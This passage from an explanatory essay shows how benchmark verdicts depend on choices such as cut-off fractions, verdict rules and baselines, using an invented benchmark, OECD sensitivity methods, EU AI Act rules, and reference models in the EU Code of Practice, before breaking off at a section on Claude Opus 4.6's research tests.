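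Some of that stability comes from the rule that a comparison is fragile if it fails any one of the three tests. Suppose 20% of comparisons fail each test and none fails more than one, so that 60% are fragile. Even if Oh relaxed one test until every comparison passed it, 40% would still be fragile because they fail one of the other two. To find out how low the share of fragile comparisons can go, he would have to relax all three tests together.

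Verdicts can also stay the same because few of the tested systems score near the cut-off. If four systems score 20, 25, 90 and 95, every cut-off from 26 to 90 gives the same verdicts. But if a fifth system scores 60, whether it passes depends on which of those cut-offs is used. Benchmark makers should therefore repeat the test whenever they add a system, and report how many systems scored within the range of cut-offs tested.

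Adding systems that are far apart makes a ranking look more stable without making close comparisons any more reliable. Oh found that fragile comparisons were most common among the ten best models and became rarer as he extended the analysis to the best 60. The same happens in EverydayBench, where the rank correlation between the 85% and 95% cut-offs is 0.87 for all 19 systems but only 0.62 for the seven that lead at 85%. Most buyers would be choosing among those seven.

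## Testing all the design choices together

Suppose the invented benchmark's makers test two of their choices separately. They first raise f from 0.80 to 0.82, which puts the cut-off on B at 61, and System X still passes. They then return f to 0.80 and assume that the experts' true average on B is 71 instead of 70. This puts the cut-off at 60.8, and X passes again. But if they make both changes together, the cut-off is 20 + 0.82 × 51 = 61.8, and X fails B and therefore the whole benchmark.

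The results of separate tests also depend on which design choices the makers start with. If they had started with the rule that a system must pass all five indicators, X would have failed at every f from 0.70 to 0.90, because its fraction on C is 0.65. They would have concluded that f doesn't matter, even though it does under the four-of-five rule.

In *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022) say that most sensitivity analyses still change one factor at a time, and they call the result a "perfunctory" test. With five design choices and three possible values for each, there are 243 combinations, but changing one choice at a time from a single starting combination covers only 11 of them.

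### The procedure for composite indicators

Statisticians who build composite indicators have a better method. These indicators combine many measures into one number, such as a country's score for innovation, and their makers have to choose the measures, weights and formula. In *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (2005), Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola proposed varying such choices to find out how reliable the resulting country rankings are. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), on which all three were lead co-authors, sets out the method in detail.

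For a benchmark, the procedure would go as follows:

1. List every choice that could reasonably have been different, such as the indicators, the baselines, f and the verdict rule.
2. Give each choice a set of values that somebody could defend.
3. Recompute the verdict for every combination, or for a random sample if there are too many.
4. Report the share of combinations that leads to each verdict.
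5. Work out which choices cause most of the variation.

A random sample doesn't need to be huge. With 1,000 combinations, the standard error of a share near 40% is about 1.5 percentage points.

The OECD tested the design choices together on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators, including patents, internet use and schooling. Each run randomly chose how to rescale the indicators, which one to leave out (if any), how to combine them, how to set the weights, and which of 20 experts to ask about the weights. Across 23 countries, the average shift from the published rank was almost three places, and in some runs it was as high as nine. Countries in the middle of the table moved much more than those at the top or bottom. Similarly, systems far from a cut-off keep their verdicts.

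Benchmark makers could also add measurement error to the list of choices by drawing X's scores at random in each run from the values that sampling error allows. They should still report a version with the scores fixed, because more tasks would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't settle a disagreement about f.

### Fifteen verdicts on System X

The invented benchmark is small enough to work through by hand. This example uses five values of f and three verdict rules, with everything else unchanged.

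| Verdict rule | f = 0.70 | f = 0.75 | f = 0.80 | f = 0.85 | f = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all five | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Pass at least four | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Average fraction of at least f | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |

X passes in 6 of the 15 combinations, or 40%. The average expert would pass in all 15 and the trivial program in none, so these two known cases give no reason to exclude any combination.

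The 40% depends on which values of f the makers chose to include, so it is not the probability that X has the ability. If they added 0.60 and 0.65, X would pass in 12 of 21 combinations, or 57%. If they added 0.95 and 1.00 instead, it would pass in 6 of 21, or 29%, even though its ability would be the same. The calculation also gives every combination equal weight, although hardly anyone would find them all equally convincing.

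Even passing in all 15 combinations wouldn't show that X has the ability, because every combination uses the same tasks. If X had memorised the answers, it could pass under every rule. The OECD asks whether a robust index is necessarily a sensible one and answers "Certainly not", because the index also needs a sound account of what it is supposed to measure.

System Y, whose fractions are all just below 0.80, also passes in 6 of the 15 combinations, but not the same 6 as X. It passes under all three rules when f is 0.70 or 0.75 and fails under all three at higher values. The 40% pass rate that X and Y share doesn't show this difference. People who disagree about whether Y should pass only need to discuss f, but for X they may also need to discuss the rule.

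### Which choice matters most

Analysts measure the influence of each choice by how much of the variation in the results it accounts for. The verdict v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For X, the average of v is 0.4 and its variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The first-order sensitivity index of a design choice d is

S = Var(E[v | d]) / Var(v),

where E[v | d] is the average verdict for a given value of d. In plain language, S is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on d.

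The average verdict is 2/3 when f is 0.70, 0.75 or 0.80, and 0 when f is 0.85 or 0.90. These averages have a variance of 0.107. The total variance is 0.24, so the choice of f explains 0.107/0.24 = 44% of it. The averages for the three rules are 0, 0.6 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.08, so the choice of rule explains 0.08/0.24 = 33%.

The remaining 22% comes from the interaction between the two choices, because the value of f matters only if the makers don't require all five passes, and the rule matters only if f is 0.80 or lower.

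The total sensitivity index includes these interactions. It is

T = E(Var[v | all choices except d]) / Var(v),

which is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if people had agreed on everything except d. If the rule is "pass all five", the verdict doesn't vary with f at all. Under each of the other two rules, its variance across the five values of f is 0.24. The average is 0.16, so T for f is 0.16/0.24 = 0.67. For the rule, T is 0.56. The two total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

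When the result is pass or fail, T is proportional to how often the verdict reverses if we start from a random combination, redraw one choice at random and keep the other. For X, redrawing f reverses the verdict 32% of the time, and redrawing the rule reverses it 27% of the time. Dividing these figures by 0.48, which is twice the variance, gives the total indices again. When there are too many combinations to list, a computer can estimate T by sampling them in this way.

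If the makers have time to settle only one choice, it should be the one with the highest first-order index, which is f for X. They can ignore a choice only if its total index is zero. For Y, f has a total index of 1 and the rule has a total index of 0, so the makers don't need to debate the rule for Y.

A choice with a very small first-order index can still matter a great deal. The OECD reports these figures for the average change in rank on the Technology Achievement Index:

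| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| How to rescale the indicators | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Which indicator to leave out | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| How to combine the indicators | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| How to set the weights | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Which expert to ask | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The first-order indices add up to only 0.50, so half of the variance comes from interactions. Someone who looked only at the first column would probably ignore the weights, which affect up to a third of the variance. Some of the interaction is built into the design, because one of the three weighting methods calculates the weights from the data and doesn't use the experts. But the results for the Netherlands show that this doesn't explain all of the interaction. The country ranked anywhere from 6th to 16th depending on how the analysts combined the indicators and set the weights, and neither choice alone explains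 that range.

When the OECD repeated the analysis using only a weighted average to combine the indicators, the rankings became much more stable. It recommends that developers agree on a common approach, since an index is unlikely to be robust while they disagree on one. This is good advice if they have a reason for their choice. The makers of the invented benchmark could also make X's verdict completely stable by requiring all five passes, but this would only hide the disagreement from readers who think four are enough.

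### Swapping the baseline

Some choices, such as the baseline, have no natural scale, so the makers can only replace one option with another. Suppose an earlier model scored 70, 64, 40, 69 and 66 on the five indicators, and the makers now pass a system on an indicator if it does at least as well as this model.

| Indicator | X's score | Cut-off from experts | Result | Earlier model's score | Result |
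|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 66 | pass | 70 | pass |
| B | 61 | 60 | pass | 64 | fail |
| C | 44 | 53 | fail | 40 | pass |
| D | 74 | 71 | pass | 69 | pass |
| E | 67 | 65 | pass | 66 | pass |

X passes four indicators with either baseline, so the overall verdict is unchanged. But it fails C when the baseline is the experts and B when the baseline is the earlier model. X has improved on C since the earlier model but is still weak compared with the experts. On B it is close to the experts but slightly worse than the earlier model. Anyone who compared only the overall verdicts would miss the weakness on C and the decline on B.

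X passes with both baselines on only three indicators (A, D and E), so it would fail if its makers wanted to claim that it is both close to the experts and no worse than the earlier model on at least four.

The makers also have to reconsider f when they change the baseline. If they kept f at 0.8 and replaced the experts' averages with the earlier model's scores, the cut-offs would fall to between 33 and 59 and X would pass all five. But that would only show that X had kept most of its predecessor's ability, which is less than one would expect of a new model.

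The two baselines support different claims, so the makers should report the swap separately from the 15 combinations. But two groups of experts, such as specialists from two hospitals, could reasonably go into the same analysis if the claim is about specialists in general.

### Dropping one indicator at a time

The makers can also leave out each indicator in turn and recompute the verdict. They first have to decide what "four of five" means with only four indicators. If it means "at most one failure", a system needs three passes out of four. If it means "at least 80%", the system needs all four, because three out of four is 75%.

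| Indicator dropped | At most one failure | At least 80% passed | Average fraction of at least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | fail (0.79) |
| B | pass | fail | pass (0.81) |
| C | pass | pass | pass (0.85) |
| D | pass | fail | pass (0.80) |
| E | pass | fail | pass (0.80) |

Under the first reading, X passes whichever indicator the makers drop, but under the second it passes only if they drop C. The two readings are identical for five indicators, so the makers may never have noticed that they had to choose. Under the average rule, X needs its high score on A to pass.

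The joint analysis can include this test too. The choices are then which indicators to use (all five or any four), the same five values of f, and three rules (no failures, at most one failure, or an average of at least f). X passes in 39 of the 90 combinations, or 43%. The choice of which indicator to drop has a first-order index of only 0.05 but a total index of 0.19. Dropping C can make X pass if the rule allows no failures, but dropping an indicator never changes the verdict if the rule allows one failure.

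An indicator may be worth keeping even if dropping it doesn't change the current results. The OECD found that telephones and electricity had little influence on the Technology Achievement Index. Without them, 18 of the 23 countries kept their rank and none moved more than two places, so the OECD suggests leaving both out. This makes sense for a ranking of those countries. But on a benchmark for hospital systems, an indicator of whether the doses are right would have no effect as long as every tested system got them right, and the makers would still need it to catch the first system that didn't.

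A large effect is harder to interpret. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 158 AI benchmarks on three components: how well a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, how far current models are from the maximum score, and how many capable models report results on it. Removing the second component moved benchmarks by 16 places on average, and one by 82. Zhu, Wang and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence that each component adds something, but it also means that two people who disagree about whether to include a component can get very different rankings.

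### Stable rankings, unstable categories

The *Benchmark Health Index* ranks benchmarks in nearly the same order when most of its other design choices are changed. One component counts the pairs of models whose scores differ by more than a set threshold, normally 2% of the observed range. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues varied this threshold from 0.5% to 5%, the rank correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.958, and at least nine of the top ten benchmarks stayed in the top ten. They also varied settings in the component that measures remaining headroom and found correlations above 0.99.

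These figures are useful for picking the best benchmarks from a list. But as with EverydayBench, a stable ranking doesn't show whether any of the benchmarks is good enough to use.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 jurisdictions from 0 to 100 on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. The score is a weighted average of six categories, and cut-offs at 20, 40, 60 and 80 divide the jurisdictions into five tiers, from "unprepared" to "well prepared". Many jurisdictions can change tier even when the ranking stays nearly the same.

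| Change in the weights | Rank correlation with the original | Jurisdictions that change tier |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.995 | 1 |
| 30% each for research and adaptive capacity, 10% for each other category | 0.957 | 10 |

Nearly a third of the jurisdictions changed tier, despite a correlation of 0.957. Jurisdictions score highest in research and adaptive capacity, so giving these two categories more weight raises the average score from 33 to about 40, the cut-off for "partially prepared". Almost all jurisdictions move up together, so their order hardly changes, but at least nine of the ten tier changes are moves up into "partially prepared", which originally had eight members.

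Rost calls this reweighting extreme, but a more reasonable change has a similar effect. With a geometric mean, which penalises very weak categories, the rank correlation is 0.982. Recomputing the scores this way from the published category results puts Australia, Canada and France below 40, so they drop from "partially" to "minimally prepared". Italy, India and Nigeria drop below 20 and become "unprepared".

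The tiers are also sensitive to noise in the scores, which language models produced and reviewers then checked. Among jurisdictions with at least three scoring runs, the standard deviation between runs averaged 4.4 points. Noise of that size can move a jurisdiction near a cut-off into another tier, but is less likely to move one in the middle of a wide tier. France (40.45) and Austria (39.25), for example, are in different tiers although they are only 1.2 points apart. Rost recommends relying on the tiers more than on exact ranks and says that the United States stayed in its tier in every run, but its scores ranged from 38.5 to 50.3, so at least one run put it below the cut-off of 40.

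Benchmark makers who publish a verdict should therefore count how many systems change verdict in each test. A rank correlation can't replace that count.

### Who chooses the ranges?

One objection is that the analyst still chooses which values to test, as with the range for a single cut-off, so a joint analysis just replaces one arbitrary number with several arbitrary ranges. Rost cites a warning from Andrea Saltelli, one of the statisticians behind the method, that without rigorous sensitivity analysis a composite indicator can be "constructed to tell any story". If the objection is right, an analyst could also construct the sensitivity analysis to tell any story.

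A partial answer, from the handbook that Saltelli helped to write, is to take the ranges from real disagreement. The weights in its example come from 20 experts, and all three ways of combining the indicators have supporters. The OECD concludes only that the Technology Achievement Index is not a robust measure if the ranges truly reflect what experts know and disagree about. Before anyone sees a score, a benchmark's makers could set their ranges the same way, by asking the people who will rely on the verdict which f and which rule they would choose.

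This makes the analysis easier to challenge, though it doesn't remove the analyst's influence. A reader who thinks requiring all five passes is unreasonable can cross out that row of X's table, which leaves 6 passes out of 10. Someone who also rejects any f above 0.80 is left with 6 out of 6. Readers can do this only if the makers publish the whole table, not just the 40%.

The objection is also stronger against a stable result than against an unstable one. If one defensible combination reverses the verdict, the verdict depends on the makers' choices, whatever else they tested. But a verdict that holds under every combination tested may still change under one that nobody thought to include.

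Saltelli's other reply is a test that needs no ranges. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe the joint analysis as "invasive", because the analyst has to invent alternative versions of the index. They propose leaving the index as it is and checking whether each component has as much influence on the results as its weight suggests. They measure this influence with the first-order index again, but apply it to the components' scores instead of the design choices. It gives the share of the variance in the overall score that would disappear, on average, if everyone had the same score on one component. They call the joint analysis a stress test and this one a test of internal coherence.

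Weights can be a poor guide to influence. In one of their examples, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration, and all three vary equally between staff. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the index of influence is 0.66 for teaching and only 0.23 for publications. The figures can add up to more than 1 because correlated components share some of their influence. A researcher could fairly complain that the dean's formula gives teaching almost three times as much influence as publications.

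Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps in real rankings. In the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking, the teacher-student ratio had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence. The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and national income per person 33%, yet the two had almost the same influence because they were closely correlated. In most of the indices they studied, no set of positive weights could have given the components their intended importance.

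The same can happen to a benchmark that averages its indicators. Suppose the systems' anchored fractions have a standard deviation of 0.20 on A and 0.05 on each of the other four, and the indicators are uncorrelated. A then accounts for 80% of the variance in the average, although its weight is 20%. The benchmark would rank systems mostly by A, and its makers might not realize this.

This is a useful check on weights, but it serves a different purpose from the joint analysis. The makers can't use it to decide whether f should be 0.80 or 0.85, or whether four passes are enough. Its results also depend on which systems they tested, since an indicator has little influence if all those systems score about the same on it.

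The test also depends partly on the analyst's choices. Paruolo and colleagues estimate a component's influence by fitting a smooth curve through the data, and they have to decide how smooth it should be. With their preferred settings, a university ranking from Shanghai matched its stated weights better than the Times ranking did, but with some other settings they tried, the Times ranking matched better.

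## Publishing cut-offs and changing them later

System X passes in 6 of the 15 combinations of f and verdict rule, so makers who chose a combination after seeing its scores could give it either verdict. They might do this without meaning to. If they hoped X would pass, an f of 0.80 would probably seem sensible to them. The best protection is to publish f and the verdict rule before testing any system whose ability is in doubt.

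### What to fix before the first run

Anchored cut-offs depend on baselines, so the makers should choose the baselines and the formula first. They can then measure the baselines, calculate the cut-offs and publish the whole plan with a date. For the invented benchmark, it might look like this:

| Choice | Published plan |
|---|---|
| Floor baseline | best trivial program of those tried |
| Reference baseline | average of five experts on each indicator |
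| Formula | floor + 0.8 × (reference − floor) |
| Cut-offs, A to E | 66, 60, 53, 71, 65 |
| Verdict rule | at least four of five indicators passed |
| Undecided | the 95% intervals allow both a pass and a fail overall |
| Ranges for the sensitivity analysis | f from 0.79 to 0.87; four or five passes required |
| Number of runs | one, with no retries |

Under this plan, X's verdict is "undecided" because all five of its intervals contain the cut-off. The makers would also have to report that its four passes depend on f.

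The plan should also cover broken tasks. System Y fell one task short on every indicator. Suppose the makers later found two broken tasks on each indicator, both of which Y had failed. If they removed these tasks and kept the cut-offs as percentages, Y would go from no passes to five. On B, for example, its score would rise from 59% to 60.2% (59 out of 98). The makers should remove broken tasks, but they should look for them without knowing which ones Y failed, and should recalculate the baselines too.

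### What STREAM asks developers to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who test a model for a dangerous capability to give the score ranges that would indicate that the model has or lacks it, to justify those ranges, and to state whether they set them before or after the test.

In one sample answer, an evaluator agrees beforehand that a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, because science undergraduates score 60% and the multiple-choice test is probably much easier than real laboratory work. For the same reason, a score of 60% or more is only weak evidence of that skill and leads to further testing. A plain "pass" or "fail" would hide the fact that the cut-off can support one conclusion much better than the other.

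If a developer has no human baseline, it should explain why and offer another comparison. In one sample answer, a panel of eight biosecurity experts agrees over three rounds that scores of 45% to 65% are moderately concerning and higher scores are highly concerning. A developer whose model is not among the most advanced can compare it with a stronger model. But STREAM warns of a "ratcheting" effect, in which increasingly capable comparison models hide how capable the new model is in absolute terms.

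Developers should also state which results could have significantly changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the sample answer, the developer will raise the model's risk level if at least three of these five conditions hold:

- The model beats the experts' average on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
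- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests show a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks it needs stronger safeguards.

This rule looks too lenient. A model could beat the experts on every benchmark and raise novices' success by 60 points without reaching the higher risk level, because it would meet only two conditions. But the developer has shared the rule with the British and American government institutes that test AI models, so they can object before there are any results.

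STREAM grades what developers disclose, so a developer that chose its score ranges after seeing the results can still get full marks by admitting it. This is reasonable for a reporting standard, but full marks don't show that the developer committed to its ranges in advance. Developers may change a registered interpretation when new facts emerge, as long as they say so.

### The legal duty in Article 9(8)

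The EU's AI Act will legally require providers of high-risk AI systems to set test metrics and thresholds in advance. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose" before putting them on the market, and earlier in development where appropriate.

A metric is the quantity a provider measures, such as the share of qualified applicants that a recruitment tool wrongly rejects. The Article doesn't define "probabilistic thresholds", but the natural reading is a limit on how often something may go wrong, such as 5%. Providers should decide in advance how to treat sampling error. If the tool wrongly rejects 3 of 100 qualified applicants, the measured rate is 3%, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the true rate is about 7%. The tool passes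 if the threshold applies to the measured rate, but fails if the provider has to show that the true rate is below 5%.

The Article sets no numerical thresholds and doesn't require providers to publish their own. It also doesn't plainly forbid a provider from lowering a threshold after its system fails and then testing again, although the new threshold would still have to suit the system's purpose. A dated record of every threshold and test would let a regulator see such changes.

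The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it from the original date of 2 August 2026. Under the European Union's *Article 113*, as amended, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in education and employment. For AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues.

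### Saying which cut-offs are engineering choices

A plan is easier to criticise if its makers say where each number comes from. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) do this for a method of checking benchmarks in *Auditing the Audit*. They edited the questions in five safety benchmarks and measured how much the answers of two small language models changed. Edits that reverse a question's meaning should usually change the answers more than edits to its format or wording. Li and colleagues therefore divide the average effect of the meaning-changing edits by the average effect of the format edits or of the wording edits, whichever is larger.

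This ratio becomes very large when the superficial edits have almost no effect. For the model Mistral on the benchmark XSTest, the ratio was about 85, because the superficial edits had an effect of only 0.012, compared with 0.99 for the other edits. Li and colleagues reject the ratio if the effect of the superficial edits is below 0.02. They call 0.02 an engineering choice, not a statistical threshold, and note that two standard errors would be about 0.07 with their 200 questions.

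Li and colleagues also tried cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.05, and none of their ten pairs of model and benchmark changed category. But they didn't try 0.07, the only value for which they mention a statistical basis. Their published figures show that at 0.07, Mistral's result on the benchmark ToxiGen, where the effect was 0.062, would move from "scorer-unvalidated" to a failed check. The change is small because neither category counts as confirmation, but it is easy to find because Li and colleagues published both the reason for their cut-off and the underlying numbers.

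The makers of the invented benchmark could likewise label the experts' average as a measurement, f as a judgement about which failures are acceptable, and the 95% level of the intervals as a convention. A critic would need new data to dispute the experts' average, but could dispute f with an argument alone.

Li and colleagues also list how they departed from their plan, which they wrote on 19 April 2026 and amended three days later. They dropped one of three models and cancelled a check by human reviewers. Under the plan, cancelling the check meant they had to stop claiming that the ratio showed whether a benchmark measures what it should, and give the ratio a more modest name. They did both. Setting a fallback in advance lets researchers respond to a setback without inventing a new standard after seeing the results. However, the paper identifies the version of the plan but doesn't include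 the plan, so readers have to trust the list of departures.

### When baselines age and tasks leak

Even a well-chosen cut-off can go out of date. Solutions may leak into training data, so that a system passes from memory. Scores may also approach the maximum. If every new system scores 98 on indicator B, they all pass the cut-off of 60, perhaps correctly. But if B measures a dangerous ability, the developer can no longer use it to rule out the danger for any new system, and learns almost nothing from running it. Developers may then stop using the test, as Anthropic did with some of its AI research tests.

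The simplest response to an ageing baseline is to keep it. This takes no extra work and keeps old and new verdicts comparable, but it works only while the tasks, tools and scoring stay the same. If the benchmark's makers replace leaked tasks with harder ones and leave the cut-off at 60, a system that used to pass may fail even though it has not become worse.

They could instead measure the experts again. Suppose experts now use AI tools and average 85 on B instead of 70. The cut-off rises to 20 + 0.8 × 65 = 72, so a system that scores 65 passes under the old baseline and fails under the new one. Both results are valid, because the old cut-off compares the system with experts working without AI and the new one compares it with experts as they work now.

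New measurements also bring new sampling error. If the makers tested five different experts every year, the cut-off on B would typically move by about 4 tasks from one year to the next, even if experts' ability never changed.

Benchmark makers can keep the same standard while changing the tasks by linking the old and new versions through shared tasks. Examiners call this equating, and use it to keep different versions of an exam equally hard to pass. For example, if the new version of B keeps 30 of the old tasks and adds 70 new ones, the 30 shared tasks link the two versions.

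| | Shared tasks solved (of 30) | All tasks solved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Older systems, old version | 15 | 50 |
| Newer systems, new version | 18 | 54 |

The newer systems solve 60% of the shared tasks and the older ones 50%, an improvement of 10 points. If the new version were as easy as the old one, the newer systems would average about 60 on it. They average 54, so the new version is about 6 tasks harder. A cut-off of 54 on the new version therefore corresponds to 60 on the old one.

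This calculation assumes that an improvement on the shared tasks carries over to the rest, which is false if the shared tasks have leaked. Suppose the newer systems had memorised six more of them, and so solved 24 shared tasks and 60 tasks in total. Their apparent improvement of 30 points would predict an average of 80. The makers would conclude that the new version was 20 tasks harder and lower the cut-off to 40. The lower cut-off would make the benchmark much easier to pass, even for systems that hadn't memorised anything.

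The makers should therefore keep the shared tasks secret and check whether any of them has suddenly become much easier than the others. They also need many shared tasks, because in the example, an error of one task in the newer systems' average on these tasks would move the cut-off by more than two tasks.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index fixes its scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, links many different benchmarks instead of two versions of one. Few models have taken every benchmark, but the benchmarks overlap in which models have taken them. Epoch AI estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, using the formula

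expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D))),

where α measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. This is much like the item response formula for single questions, but it treats each benchmark as one large question and leaves out guessing.

The data alone can't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Somebody therefore has to fix two points, as the Celsius scale originally did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

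The index of any other model is then

130 + 20 × (C − C₁) / (C₂ − C₁),

where C₁ and C₂ are the estimated abilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If these are 2.0 and 3.0, a model with an ability of 4.0 gets 170.

Even with two models' scores fixed, the other scores can change. Suppose Epoch AI added a benchmark on which GPT-5 did badly, and GPT-5's estimated ability fell to 2.9. GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition, but the model at 170 would rise to about 174, although its own estimated ability was still 4.0. If the cut-off were 172, that model would now pass because of GPT-5's result. Anyone who sets a cut-off on such an index should therefore specify which version of the data it applies to, though these changes matter little for following long-term trends.

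### The danger of a moving reference

Makers can also compare each new system with the one before it. This keeps the comparison up to date but can hide a steady decline. In the FDA's example of a non-inferiority trial, streptokinase lowered the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points, and a new drug could be up to 1.05 points worse. If a drug that is 1.05 points worse becomes the standard treatment, and researchers allow the same margin when they compare the next drug with it, that drug could be another 1.05 points worse and no better than a placebo. Statisticians call this gradual loss biocreep.

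A drug that really was worse by the full margin would rarely pass such a trial, but one that was worse by less would be more likely to pass, and these smaller losses also add up.

The same can happen with AI safeguards. Suppose a developer's first model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and the developer releases each new model if its refusal rate is at most 1 percentage point below the previous model's. If each new model loses a full point, the tenth successor refuses only 89% and answers 11 in 100 harmful requests instead of 1 in 100, although every model passed. If the developer had compared each model with the first one and allowed a total loss of 3 points, the fourth successor, at 95%, would have failed.

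The developer could instead divide the total allowance between the planned releases. With ten releases, each could lose 0.3 points. But a margin ten times smaller needs about 100 times as many test requests. If two models both refused exactly 99% of requests, the developer would have to send each about 6,000 requests to have even a 50% chance of showing that the new one was within 0.3 points of the old one. Comparing every model with the first therefore takes far fewer requests, as long as the developer can still run the first model or has kept the test unchanged.

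### Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the AI Act, allows this kind of comparison. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, gives developers lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. For example, they don't need independent outside evaluators to test the model.

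To qualify, the model must not introduce any materially different risk scenarios. Its scores on tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, allowing for a negligible margin of error, and it must have no known differences from the reference model that would materially increase the risk. Developers may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

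This last allowance would be dangerous if each model could become the reference for the next, because the minor increases would add up. The Code probably prevents such chains, but it has no explicit rule against them. A safe reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed a full risk assessment, with acceptable results and a report to the EU's AI Office. A model with "similarly safe or safer" status may have skipped parts of that assessment. The most natural reading is that such a model can't serve as a reference, so developers must always compare new models with an older model or a fully assessed one. But the Code also lets developers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and a developer might argue that a shortened assessment counts as complete. The European Commission could settle this by explicitly barring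 models with "similarly safe or safer" status from serving as references.

The Code also covers reference models that lose their status. Developers who relied on them have six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment they skipped.

The reference can still rise whenever a stronger model completes the full assessment. That is less worrying, because the assessment requires the developer to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and apply a safety margin, not just compare the model with its predecessor. These tiers would stop a gradual drift as long as they stay fixed, but developers write their own tiers and can revise them.

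Every revision needs a changelog that explains how and why the developer changed its framework, with a version number and a date. The AI Office gets the full framework, but developers only have to publish a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore never learn that a developer has moved a tier.

One exemption in the Code uses a moving reference. Developers don't have to follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if at least one freely downloadable model is more capable, so the threshold rises whenever a new downloadable model surpasses the best existing one. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but it doesn't show that either model is safe.

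### How to revise a cut-off

Makers sometimes have good reasons to change a cut-off, and a ban on changes would leave them with standards they no longer believe in. They can make a change without misleading anyone by following these steps:

1. Publish the reason. It should make sense to someone who hasn't seen any scores, as did the reason for raising the *AusClinBench* cut-off to 95%.
2. State who made the decision, when they made it and which results they had already seen.
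3. Run the known cases again. The trivial program should still fail and the experts should still pass.
4. Recalculate every published verdict, and report the results under both the old and the new cut-off.
5. Keep the old verdict visible, with its date and version number.
6. Use the new cut-off as the main standard only for systems tested after the change.

Suppose the hospitals that use the invented benchmark tell its makers that a wrong pass is three times as bad as a wrong fail. The makers raise f from 0.80 to 0.87 and publish this table, which compares scores directly with the cut-offs:

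| | Version 1 (f = 0.80) | Version 2 (f = 0.87) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs, A to E | 66, 60, 53, 71, 65 | 70.9, 63.5, 57.2, 75.9, 68.5 |
| Trivial program | fail | fail |
| Average expert | pass | pass |
| System X | pass (4 of 5) | fail (1 of 5) |
| System Y | fail (0 of 5) | fail (0 of 5) |

The makers should add that X is undecided under both versions once they allow for sampling error. Under version 2, it clearly fails only on C, and the rule requires two clear fails.

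Correcting an error is different from changing a standard, because the old verdict was wrong even by the old rules. The makers should mark it as withdrawn but leave it visible. Li and colleagues propose recording what the wrong number seemed to show, how the error arose, how the makers fixed it and how much the result changed. One of their own errors gave Mistral a score of 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of social stereotypes. This looked like excellent fairness, but the software had labelled the stereotyped sentences as the correct answers. If they had only replaced the number, readers who had relied on it wouldn't have known that it meant the opposite.

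While fixing another fault, Li and colleagues accidentally made their program give the same default answer to most ToxiGen questions, and noticed only when they inspected the detailed outputs. Benchmark makers should therefore rerun the known cases after every correction, as well as after every change of cut-off.

Keeping both verdicts also helps people who have already acted on the old one. A hospital that adopted X because it passed version 1 can see that X hasn't become worse but fails the stricter standard, and can decide whether to keep using it.

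## Examining a published case: the AI research tests of Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model could do the job of a junior AI researcher. Its tests used several indicators, each with a cut-off, much like the invented benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them in enough detail for outsiders to check many of the steps.

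A model would reach Anthropic's AI R&D-4 capability threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. A model that reached it would need strong protection against theft, which Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic would also have to argue in writing that it had identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

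Most of the tests can only rule the ability out. If a model scores below the cut-off, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the ability. If it scores above, the test is no longer useful as evidence and Anthropic has to look elsewhere. Passing any number of these tests therefore doesn't show that the model has the ability. Anthropic has no rule for combining the results into a verdict. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, decide after weighing all the evidence.

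### The cut-offs and the results

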